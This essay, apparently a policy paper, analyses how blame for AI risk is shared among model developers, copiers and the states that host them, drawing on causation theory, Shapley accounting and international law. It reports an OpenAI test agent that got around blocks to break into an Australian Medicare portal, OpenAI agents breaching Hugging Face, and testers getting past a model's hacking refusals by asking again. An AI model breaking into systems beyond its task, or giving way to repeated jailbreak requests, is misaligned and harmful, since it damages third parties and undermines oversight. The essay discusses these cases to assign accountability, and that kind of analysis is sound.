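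A model that is only months behind can still do much worse on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The leading American models, tested with their outer safeguards switched off, gained full control in 20 cases, while K3 never did. K3 was still capable enough to worry about, because it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not interfere.

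AISI sees the lag as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare. Once an equally capable open model appears, its developer can't monitor or ban the people who use it. Safeguards trained into the model are often easy to remove, and sometimes users can get past them without removing them. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers usually got it to help by asking again a few times.

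### When someone else's choice intervenes

Suppose a gang steals dynamite from a quarry and blows up a bridge. The quarry owner contributed to the damage, because the bridge would still be standing without his dynamite. But most people would say that the gang, not the owner, destroyed the bridge.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain judgements like this in *Causation in the Law* (1959). On their account, a free, deliberate and informed later act normally cuts off an earlier person's responsibility for the harm. The gang knew what dynamite does, and nobody forced them to use it. If a small child had wandered into the quarry and set off the dynamite, her act wouldn't have cut off the owner's responsibility in the same way, because she wouldn't have understood what she was doing.

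The rule has an exception for people whose job was to prevent the act that followed. In *Stansbie v Troman*, an English case from 1948, a decorator working alone in a client's house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and took some jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the court made the decorator pay because the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out.

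In his essay *Causing Voluntary Actions*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that the more predictable a later act is, the less it breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm, even if the later act is freely chosen. This seems right for AI. Developers and governments have warned for years that people might misuse powerful models, so they can hardly call that misuse unforeseeable.

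How much blame the quarry owner shares therefore depends on how the gang got the dynamite:

- If he left crates of it by the road with a sign saying "free", he shares the blame. The gang still chose to blow up the bridge, but he armed strangers without asking what they wanted it for.
- If he kept it in a shed with a padlock that he knew was broken, he is to blame for carelessness, like the decorator.
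- If he kept it behind a steel door with guards, and the gang spent a month digging a tunnel, almost all of the blame falls on the gang.

Blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided, so a gang that steals dynamite and blows up a bridge is no less guilty because the owner's padlock was broken. Even a careful owner might have to explain why he kept so much dynamite next to the bridge.

Z.ai and Moonshot publish their models' weights, so they don't choose who downloads them, and they know that some users will remove the safeguards. Whether they are to blame depends on how dangerous the models are and what good they do. Giving garden spades to strangers, for example, wouldn't be blameworthy even if one of them eventually hit a neighbour with a spade.

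Published research is also given away, but it is usually much less dangerous. In 2017, Google's researchers could not have foreseen what people would build with the transformer. A team that published step-by-step instructions for training a model to break into power grids could not claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

Responsibility for distillation is harder to assign. Anthropic didn't mean to supply the developers who used false identities to copy its models, but it chose to sell access to strangers and took their money. It can point to its bans, its detection systems and its refusal to sell in China. A critic could reply that a company deceived through 24,000 accounts should have checked its customers more carefully. Reports that newer safeguards have slowed Chinese developers strengthen that criticism a little, because they suggest that better checks were possible. But the buyers also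 became harder to detect over time, and a company can only be expected to stop deceptions that it could have detected at a reasonable cost.

Checks on a model's outputs may limit which abilities spread, even when the copying succeeds. The Decoder suggests that K3 did badly on the Chrome flaws because Claude blocks advanced hacking requests, so any answers Moonshot collected would have contained little about hacking. This is the outlet's inference, and Moonshot may instead have worked less on that skill. If the inference is right, Anthropic passed on much less of Claude's dangerous capability than of its general capability.

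A developer that independently rediscovers a method, taking nothing from the first developer, is responsible for what it builds. The first developer may still have shown that the method works or made others hurry.

Several routes can combine. If Moonshot did distil Claude and then published K3, it would have both deceived Anthropic and made the resulting model available to anyone. A criminal who used K3 could do so because Moonshot freely chose to publish it. It would be odd to hold Anthropic more responsible for that choice than Moonshot.

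### What reasonable protection would mean

If a thief takes a model's weights, the developer's blame depends on how well it guarded them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing staff and attacking suppliers. It defined five levels of security, ranging from one that keeps out amateurs to one meant to withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states.

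Many of RAND's recommendations are ordinary precautions, such as keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer employees access to them, and hiring outsiders to attempt a break-in. A company that neglects these precautions leaves its weights poorly protected. But RAND thought protection against the most capable states would take years of further investment.

Some developers have since improved their security. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable models. It said these should stop most attackers, but did not claim they would stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. The standard of security that seems reasonable has also risen since RAND wrote, because models have become much more capable and a theft would do more harm.

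It would be unfair to call a company careless because foreign spies defeated security that nobody could have improved. But if the company, and perhaps the government that supervises it, knows that no available security will keep out the most determined thieves, theft is a foreseeable risk of building the model at all. The company then has to justify building the model despite that risk, and having the best available security isn't enough on its own.

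### If B can only copy

Copying also changes the numbers in the two-country example. Suppose B can develop frontier AI only by copying A. If A stays out, B has nothing to copy, so the risk from B alone falls from 12% to 0%. The risk is still 5% from A alone and 20% from both together.

| Order | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| B first, then A | 20 | 0 | 20 |
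| Average | 12.5 | 7.5 | 20 |

When B comes first, it adds no risk by itself, so the method credits A with all 20 points when A joins. A's Shapley share rises from 6.5 to 12.5 and B's falls from 13.5 to 7.5, although B is as careless as before and the total risk hasn't changed. In the original case, B could create 12 points of risk by itself, so the method assigned all 12 to B. Now those points require A to build something worth copying and B to run a careless project. The method splits such points equally, which moves 6 of the 12 from B to A.

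The calculation leaves out how B got the model, so it doesn't show that A is more to blame than B. A's share is 12.5 whether it published the weights, left them on an unprotected server, or lost them to spies who spent two years breaking in. A would deserve some blame in the first case and more sympathy than blame in the last. Even then, like the driver whose brakes failed, it might owe something towards putting things right.

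Each side of the distillation dispute claims credit in a way that implies it caused more of the risk. An American official who says that China caught up mainly by copying implies that the American causal share is larger than it looks. Moonshot's claim to have made its own discoveries implies that more of the risk from its models is China's alone.

Real developers probably fall between the two cases, because a company that copies a model could often have developed it alone, only later. If the figures are the chance of a catastrophe in one year, and B could have developed the same model six months later without copying, B alone would carry a risk of about 6% in that year. The Shapley shares become 9.5 for A and 10.5 for B, so B's share is again slightly larger.

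The answer therefore depends on how long B would have taken without copying, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI's figure of four months is for open developers who could read published papers, study other open models and perhaps distil closed ones. Without those sources, they would presumably have taken longer. The recent delays at Z.ai and Moonshot might eventually help researchers estimate how much longer, but it will be hard to separate the effect of less copying from that of new American restrictions on renting overseas computing power, which took effect in November 2026.

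### Why exported coal is easier to count

Climate accounting has a similar problem with exported fuel. People disagree about whether to assign the emissions to the country that supplies the fuel or the one that burns it, but they are dividing a known quantity. If Australia sells Japan 1,000 tonnes of coal, burning it releases roughly 2,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, whether we assign all of it to Japan, all of it to Australia, or half to each.

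Coal has this property because a buyer can burn it only once, whereas everyone who downloads a model gets a full copy and the publisher still has the original. In the copying example, suppose a third country, D, also copies A and adds another 15 points of risk. The total becomes 35 points, and A's share rises from 12.5 to 20 points, although A did nothing new. A publisher's share can keep growing like this for as long as people download its model.

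The buyer of coal is also easy to identify, because customs officers record the shipment and the power station's location is known. A model's publisher may not know who is running it, because anyone who downloads it can pass on copies.

China has run into this difficulty in trying to control AI exports. In October 2026 its government proposed adding AI technologies to a list of controlled exports, and required companies to register such exports in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that what counts as exporting is less clear for a model than for a piece of metal.

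A closed model that customers use over the internet is more like electricity from the company's own power station. The company can see how much each customer uses and can cut off anyone who misuses it. Distillation weakens the comparison because it lets a customer train a copy of the model on its outputs, and a customer can't copy a power station by using its electricity.

In one respect, though, a coal exporter has less of an excuse than a publisher of open weights. The exporter knows that each shipment will warm the planet, because power stations burn nearly all the coal they buy. The publisher can expect only a few of the many people who download a model to do harm with it, and the good the others do counts in the publisher's favour.

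### The case for openness

Open models do a lot of good. According to AISI, users can run them without sending data to a company, adapt them to particular jobs, and rely on them not to change or disappear. A hospital in Belize that uses a closed American model has to trust the developer with patients' records and hope the developer keeps offering the service. With an open model, the hospital could run its own copy and keep the records in the building.

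Open models can also be much cheaper. At advertised prices, one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was less capable at these attacks, but for many ordinary jobs a poorer country might reasonably accept a weaker model at a small fraction of the price. This matters for Hansson's test of fair risk-taking, because publishing weights gives people outside the frontier states some of the benefit as well as the risk.

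Openness also lets outsiders look for problems. Some safety research, including some that AISI does, is possible only with access to the weights. If only the developer can examine a model, everyone else has to trust the developer's account of what it found.

Open models can help with defence too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

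An experiment with the Firefox browser supports Papadatos's point about speed. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, another open model from Z.ai, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with an open model could therefore exploit a flaw that the developers had already fixed, before users received the update.

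The benefits and dangers of openness are also spread unevenly. A release might save lives on balance and still leave a small clinic without security staff worse off. Publishers could help the clinic by waiting longer before releasing the models that are best at hacking, and by using the delay to get defences to places that can't build their own. For a model that was good at designing biological viruses, a delay of a few months would probably be too short, because a hospital can install a software update overnight but a new vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured.

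## From AI companies to the states that host them

The releases, leaks and fake accounts described so far were mostly the work of companies and individuals. An argument that frontier states are responsible therefore needs the fourth premise of the climate argument, that the acts of companies and people in a country count as the country's. International law generally does not attribute private acts to the state in this way, but it gives governments duties of their own, and a government that neglects them can be responsible for much the same harm.

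### When a company's acts count as the state's

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, completed articles on state responsibility that courts often rely on. Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its ministries, courts and regional governments. Under Article 8, it is responsible for the conduct of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Under Article 11, it is responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own.

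These exceptions are narrow. In the 1980s the United States funded, armed and trained the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for that support, but not for the Contras' own abuses, because it had not controlled the operations in which those abuses happened. Adoption is also rare. The usual example is Iran, whose leaders endorsed the students' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 and kept the hostages there.

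An ordinary AI company fits none of the three articles. If OpenAI's software breaks into a server in Sydney, the break-in does not count as an act of the United States, just as a bank robbery by an Australian tourist in Auckland does not count as an act of Australia.

But a government can be responsible for failing to prevent harm by private parties. Imagine a landlord who rents a workshop to a firework maker, and the workshop explodes and breaks the neighbours' windows. The explosion isn't the landlord's act. But if he knew that his tenant smoked at the workbench, had the right to inspect the building and never did, the neighbours have a complaint against him as well as the tenant. Under the corresponding duty in international law, called *due diligence*, a state must take reasonable measures to stop activities under its control from harming other states. If it does and the harm happens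 anyway, it has met that duty.

The rule developed from a dispute about a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. The United States brought its claim against Canada, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another. The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had agreed in advance to take responsibility for the smelter. But governments restated the principle for environmental damage in general at Stockholm in 1972 and at Rio in 1992.

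The International Law Commission set out the details in a second set of articles, also from 2001, on preventing harm from hazardous activities. A state should require its permission for such activities, assess the danger first, and warn and consult the countries that might suffer. The articles cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of lesser harm. This seems to describe frontier AI well. But the articles are not a treaty, and they apply only to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". An escaped virus would qualify, a stolen database probably would not, and a power cut could be disputed.

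Timing is a further problem. Under the articles on state responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. On that reading, no frontier state has yet breached a duty to prevent an AI catastrophe. But a state can breach a duty to assess a danger without proof that harm followed. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road beside a border river without first studying the environmental effects, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant damage. A frontier state that never examined the danger from its laboratories might already have breached a similar duty.

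### Whether states must already regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues need roughly seven steps to argue that existing law already obliges states to regulate AI:

1. At Rio, governments adopted the precautionary principle for threats of serious or irreversible damage.
2. The principle now extends beyond the environment, since treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety also use it.
3. It requires states to act and doesn't merely permit them to. In 2011 a chamber of the international tribunal for the law of the sea linked precaution to due diligence, and applied both wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
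4. The right to life also requires precaution. The UN Human Rights Committee says that states must respond to reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and that a state can violate the right even if nobody dies.
5. Human rights law doesn't bind companies directly, so the state has to control them.
6. This duty protects people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that states can be responsible for serious harm to foreigners from activities that originate in their territory.
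7. States must therefore assess the danger from AI, regulate the licensing, operation and security of the work, and hold those at fault to account.

The fourth step avoids the timing problem, because a state's inaction could be a violation before any catastrophe happens. It also fits cases about industrial hazards, in which the European Court of Human Rights has held that states must protect people who live near dangerous waste sites and reservoirs even before an accident.

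The second step is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who argued in 2007 that the precautionary principle in general international law covers only the environment. They also cite the World Trade Organization's appeal judges, who said in 1998 that the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel added that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle. If Trouwborst is right, the principle would cover emissions from AI companies' data centres but not the danger from their models.

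Druzin and colleagues want to go further by making developers prove that their products are safe before selling them. They concede that this reading lacks enough international support. In a 2010 ruling on a dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in this way.

The human rights steps can hold without the second step, but they have their own weakness. Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia as evidence that a threat needn't be imminent. The Human Rights Committee did consider dangers that rising seas would pose in 10 to 15 years, but it found no violation of the right to life, partly because that period gave Australia time to protect the islands. A frontier state could likewise argue that it still has time to address the danger from AI, though this would be less convincing if the danger was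 close or the government had no plan.

The treaties also only weakly bind the two leading frontier AI states. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but never ratified it. The United States has ratified it but has long maintained that it doesn't protect people outside American territory. Druzin and colleagues can answer that the right to life is customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. But customary law alone doesn't give a farmer in Bangladesh a court in which to sue the American government.

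One can accept the law but still object to the policy. John McGinnis, a law professor, argues that regulating AI now would sacrifice sure benefits to avoid speculative harms. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a fair reply to a blanket refusal to regulate, but it doesn't help a government judge which measures would do more good than harm.

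The claim that international law already requires states to regulate extinction risk is plausible as a proposal for what the law should require, but a court probably would not enforce such a rule yet. The narrower claim, that a state must take reasonable care over hazardous activities in its territory, is much better established. The International Court of Justice applied the same standard to climate change in 2025.

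### The agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how these rules would apply to harm from a real AI system. In an internal test in June 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a research question about public spending on medicine. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get unpublished data from an Australian health institute, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It listed files, read parts of the internal program files and created a small test file, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages that the Australian government released in November.

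The damage was slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal held only aggregate figures, that OpenAI found no sign the agent had seen patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The delay angered the government more. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but told nobody in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard after nine days.

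OpenAI did not dispute that its agent was responsible. It said its models "took actions we did not intend" and apologised publicly. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have informed those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

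Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes him saying that the agent met blocks and "found a way around those blocks". ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that his government set up a task force to consider whether anyone had committed a crime, whether to involve the police, and whether Australian law was adequate. The government also considered making companies report AI security incidents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome, and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. These steps concerned OpenAI and Australia's own laws, and news reports mention no claim against the United States.

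Such a claim would have been weak. OpenAI is not an organ of the American government, nothing suggests that officials directed the agent, and the government did not adopt the intrusion as its own. Australia would therefore have had to show that the United States failed to exercise due diligence. The harm was probably too small and not physical enough for the articles on prevention to apply. The American government could also have said that it had no warning of this behaviour in June, since OpenAI apparently didn't notice the intrusion until later in the summer.

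A claim over a similar intrusion a year later would be stronger. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a group of State attorneys general (2026) wrote to the company that its products and its inability to control them might pose "an imminent risk of substantial and irreparable harm". Under Article 4, state officials are organs of the United States, so the country would find it difficult to deny afterwards that its authorities had known of the danger. But the letter also helps the United States by showing that officials were using existing law to investigate, so Australia would have to argue that letters were not enough.

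The incident could be traced to one company without anyone calculating national shares of AI risk. This was partly luck, since Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, as Kwon agreed. OpenAI found the intrusion in its own records. It later said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases, and by then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A criminal who ran a downloaded model on his own computer would not send such an email, and the model's publisher would have no records to search.

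### Two treaties that settle the matter in advance

If the agent had shut down Australian hospitals, it is unclear who would have owed the victims compensation. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that liability law is mostly national, while AI harm often crosses borders. In one of her examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients can probably sue the local company, but the law doesn't settle whether the American developer owes them anything. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warns in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that the growing differences between national rules make it harder to agree on who is accountable.

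Governments have dealt with this problem before by deciding in advance who pays for an accident. A 1972 convention makes the launching state liable for damage from space objects. The main nuclear conventions, starting with one signed in Paris in 1960, make the plant's operator liable.

| | Space convention | Nuclear conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The launching state, even for a private launch | The operator, even if a supplier was at fault |
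| Whether victims must prove fault | Not for damage on the ground | No |
| Limit on the amount | None | Usually a cap |
| Who makes the claim | The victims' government | The victims, usually in the country of the accident |

In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the search and clean-up, and the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. Canada did not need to investigate why the satellite failed or whether the engineers had been careless. After Chernobyl, the nuclear liability conventions did not help the countries under the fallout, because the Soviet Union had joined none of them, and it paid those countries nothing.

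Suppose an American company's AI agent did $10 billion of damage in Belize. Under a rule like the one for space, Belize would claim compensation from the US government, which could then recover the money from the company. Under a rule like the nuclear one, Belizeans would probably have to sue the company in an American court. If the treaty capped liability at $1 billion, they would not receive the other $9 billion unless governments had agreed to add public money.

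The space rule is better for Belize, but it is harder to apply to AI. A rocket leaves from one place at a known time, whereas an AI model might be trained in Texas by a company with researchers in London, and then run on a server in Singapore. The space convention partly solves this problem, because several countries can count as launching states for the same object, and a victim can claim the full amount from any of them. Belize wouldn't have to decide whether Google's Gemini was British or American. But a launching state for an open model could face claims for decades over copies it couldn't recall. Governments accepted the space rule when almost all launches were their own, and they might not accept it for private software.

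The nuclear rule would also simplify the problem of the chipmaker, country C in the earlier invented example, whose Shapley share was larger than either developer's. Nuclear operators pay even when a faulty part caused the accident, so that victims have one defendant and suppliers don't each need their own insurance. A similar rule for AI would, for convenience, exempt C from paying even though it contributed to the risk.

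Tran is more interested in compensation schemes that don't depend on fault. During the Covid-19 pandemic, an international programme paid people who suffered serious vaccine side effects, including in countries with weak courts, without making them prove that anyone had made a mistake. She thinks this approach suits AI because victims would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model. But she has doubts about using public money, because vaccines protected everybody, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit. A state-funded scheme could leave taxpayers covering the losses while shareholders keep the gains. She also expects rivalry between countries to make any binding scheme hard to agree on.

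Tran notes an exception for governments that are deeply involved in the dangerous activity or benefit directly from it. Whether the exception covers the leading frontier states depends on what they have done for their AI companies.

### When a government helps to create the danger

Governments have supported AI companies through subsidies, purchases and deregulation. They resemble a landlord who lends a firework maker money for powder, buys his rockets and takes down the "no smoking" signs. Such a landlord has helped to create the danger, unlike one who merely collects rent.

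Subsidies are the weakest evidence of the three. The Chinese and American public money described earlier went to AI of all kinds, including systems unrelated to catastrophe risk. Some public money also reduces the danger, such as the budget of CAISI, which tests models for hacking ability. The Nicaragua case also suggests that even heavy funding would not make a company's acts attributable to the state. A subsidy implicates a government in the danger mainly when it pays for frontier development and the government asks for no safety measures in return.

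Military contracts connect the state more closely to the work. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Companies of this size would probably have built frontier models without the money. But a government that orders a system for breaking into foreign networks is directing the work, and if its contractor then uses the system as instructed, the attack counts as the state's own act under Article 8. It would be much harder to hold the same government responsible for a chatbot that the company developed separately for the public.

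Deregulation is attributable to the state without Article 8, because presidents and governors are organs of the state and their decisions are its acts. Druzin and colleagues give two American examples. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. The Trump administration then revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI standards and said it was removing barriers to "retain global leadership in artificial intelligence".

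Removing a rule doesn't by itself breach a duty of care. Druzin and colleagues think Biden's order fell far short of addressing catastrophe, and a government might reasonably replace a bad rule with a better one. According to Oweke, the administration has since proposed federal legislation to replace the various state AI laws. The government breaches its duty only if the remaining rules fall short of reasonable care. But its stated motive counts against it, because a government that drops safeguards to lead a race can't easily claim that its companies raced on their own.

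Limits on liability are a less visible form of support. In the 1950s American companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations because one accident could ruin them. Tran describes how Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Private insurers covered roughly the first $50 to 65 million of damage, the federal government covered up to $500 million more, and nobody owed anything beyond that. The law helped victims, but it also contributed to the risk of an accident in the first place.

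A cap on liability can work as a subsidy. Like a company's inability to pay more than it owns, a cap limits how much victims can recover, but a legislature chooses the limit. If a company runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $100 billion of damage and could afford to pay for all of it, a $10 billion cap cuts its expected liability from $1 billion a year to $100 million. The other $900 million of expected loss moves to the potential victims, many of them abroad, and none of it appears in the government's budget. OpenAI has supported an American state bill to limit liability for catastrophic AI harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. If a legislature passed such a cap without providing another source of compensation, the state would be choosing to expose people to uncompensated harm.

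Frontier states therefore play an active role, and their support for AI companies makes them responsible for particular decisions, such as a contract, a veto or a cap. But that support doesn't justify treating every model built in California or Beijing as the work of its government.

### The case for holding companies responsible

Blaming the companies instead of states would avoid most of these difficulties. The companies decide what to train, know the most about it, and keep the profits. Blaming OpenAI also doesn't involve an American nurse who has never used its products, whereas she would help pay for a claim against the United States through her taxes. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, though companies that host or deploy models may deserve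 a share.

Climate researchers have developed a similar approach. In 2014 Richard Heede traced 63% of the world's industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to just 90 producers of coal, oil, gas and cement. His work gave campaigners and courts a short list of organisations that had made decisions and still existed, instead of billions of drivers and households. The equivalent list for frontier AI would be even shorter. Responsibility for Google's models would be assigned to Google, without having to settle whether the models are British or American.

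The climate list doesn't cleanly separate companies from states, though. Many of Heede's producers were state-owned, and some were government industries in centrally planned economies such as the Soviet Union. A list of AI developers would have the same problem if a government owned or directed any of them. It also wouldn't settle how to divide joint risk, because if two companies race, splitting the extra danger between them is as arbitrary as splitting it between countries A and B.

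Existing law reaches AI companies imperfectly. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks governments should start by enforcing existing laws against hacking, according to Cyprus Mail. But Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) points out that a hacking charge can require proof of intent, and no court has decided how to find intent when a program acted without human instruction. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes a new corporate crime to close this gap. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* suggests making developers liable without proof of carelessness, as courts do for people who use explosives. It notes that courts have traditionally reserved this rule for activities that threaten physical injury or property damage, so a data breach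 might not qualify.

Better laws could fix these gaps, but only governments can pass them. A company that spends six months testing a model may lose customers to one that doesn't, but a government can require every company in its territory to run the same tests. This power is the best reason to hold states responsible alongside companies. OpenAI should answer for what its agent did in the Medicare portal, the United States should answer for whether its rules gave OpenAI enough reason to prevent it, and neither can use the other's failure as an excuse.

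Foreign victims may also need a claim against a state because they can't sue the company. The farmers near the Trail smelter had trouble suing its owner, since Canadian courts would not normally hear a case about damage to land in another country. They got compensation because their government took up the claim. Belize could do the same for its citizens, but it would have much less bargaining power against the United States than the United States had against Canada.

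## The claim that the leading states are the safest developers

Belize's claim against the United States would also fail if the United States had a good enough reason for letting its companies build frontier AI, because the sixth premise of the climate argument is that the contributor had no adequate justification. Governments and companies at the AI frontier think they are justified because they believe the world is safer with them in the lead than with someone more dangerous. This is the *stewardship claim*.

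### Claims to lead and admissions of duty

The American government at first argued for leading in AI mainly by citing the benefits to the United States. Trump, quoted at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the plan's opening lines, quoted in Asia Times, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan later calls for testing frontier models for security risks. But in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios approvingly recalled Vice President J. D. Vance's attempt to move the conversation about AI "from safety to opportunity".

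By September 2026 American officials were talking about safety too. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States led the world in AI and would continue to do so "safely and responsibly" (Mint's *Trump's no ‘guardrails’ to Xi ‘human control’*). In the same speech he promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in" (Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*). The next day Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States, "as the leader in frontier superintelligence" (Trump's preferred word for AI), had acted to keep the frontier moving safely. He said this left no reason to pause or to set up global controls (Anews' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’*, 2026). The actions he listed were working with laboratories to test new models, setting up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software flaws, and clarifying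 which existing laws apply to harmful uses (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). He presented these as choices the United States had made, and told other governments to regulate on behalf of their own people.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, makes the fullest argument for an American lead. The company argues that democracies must lead because an authoritarian government could use AI to automate repression and gain a military advantage. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening controls on chips and stopping distillation. Anthropic's chief executive applies the same view to his own work in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments,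 but that going too fast would be reckless.

Chinese officials rarely claim a right to lead. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published three days after the American plan in July 2025, describes AI as an international public good and the UN as the main place to govern it. In September 2025, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that China supported the UN "playing a central role", according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. A year later, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked governments to "attach equal importance to development and security", The Indian Express reports. But China does want to lead in making the rules. In July 2026 it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan, according to The New Indian Express' *A global AI safety strategy depends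 on US-China cooperation*.

Xi Jinping came closest to admitting a special duty. At the White House on 24 September 2026 he said that China and the United States had "both the capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and keep it under human control (Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026)). He linked the duty to what the two countries can do and did not mention any danger they had created. The United States took a similar position at Rio in 1992, when it accepted leadership but not liability. Xi's remark would therefore support a demand that China do more about safety, but not a demand for compensation.

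### The premises of the stewardship claim

Nobody at the UN set out the stewardship claim in full, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Someone will build frontier AI whether or not the leading state does.
2. Whoever led instead would be more dangerous.
3. The state's effort to lead doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.
4. The state will actually use its lead to make AI safer.
5. Therefore, the world is safer with this state in the lead.

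Even if the world is safer because a state developed AI, concluding that the state was justified in doing so requires a further assumption. Many people would readily accept that assumption, but philosophers have questioned it.

### Whether someone else would build it

China has capable engineers and several companies close behind the American leaders, and Macron says France intends to join them. Even Bauschard, a critic of the race, accepts in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

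However, the timing of when someone else would build advanced AI matters a great deal. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories lack chips and have kept up by getting around American export controls and distilling American models. Someone who says this can't also claim that China would have built the same systems just as soon without the United States.

Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. By his reasoning, a country that brought frontier AI forward by two years did some harm, even if a rival would eventually have developed it.

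The premise is also stronger now than it was when the race began. In 2026 an American company can point to existing Chinese models that would take the lead if it stopped, whereas in 2016 it could only have pointed to the possibility of such models. A state might therefore be justified in continuing to develop frontier AI even though it was wrong to start, just as a driver who provokes a street race may briefly have to keep his speed up to avoid being hit from behind.

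The claim that "someone else will build it" may be true if only the United States or only China stops, but it is much less plausible if both stop, since they account for nearly all frontier development. Any other country would then take a long time to catch up, particularly if the two also stopped it from buying the necessary chips. Neither government can therefore use the claim as an excuse for not trying to reach an agreement.

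### Whether a Chinese lead would be more dangerous

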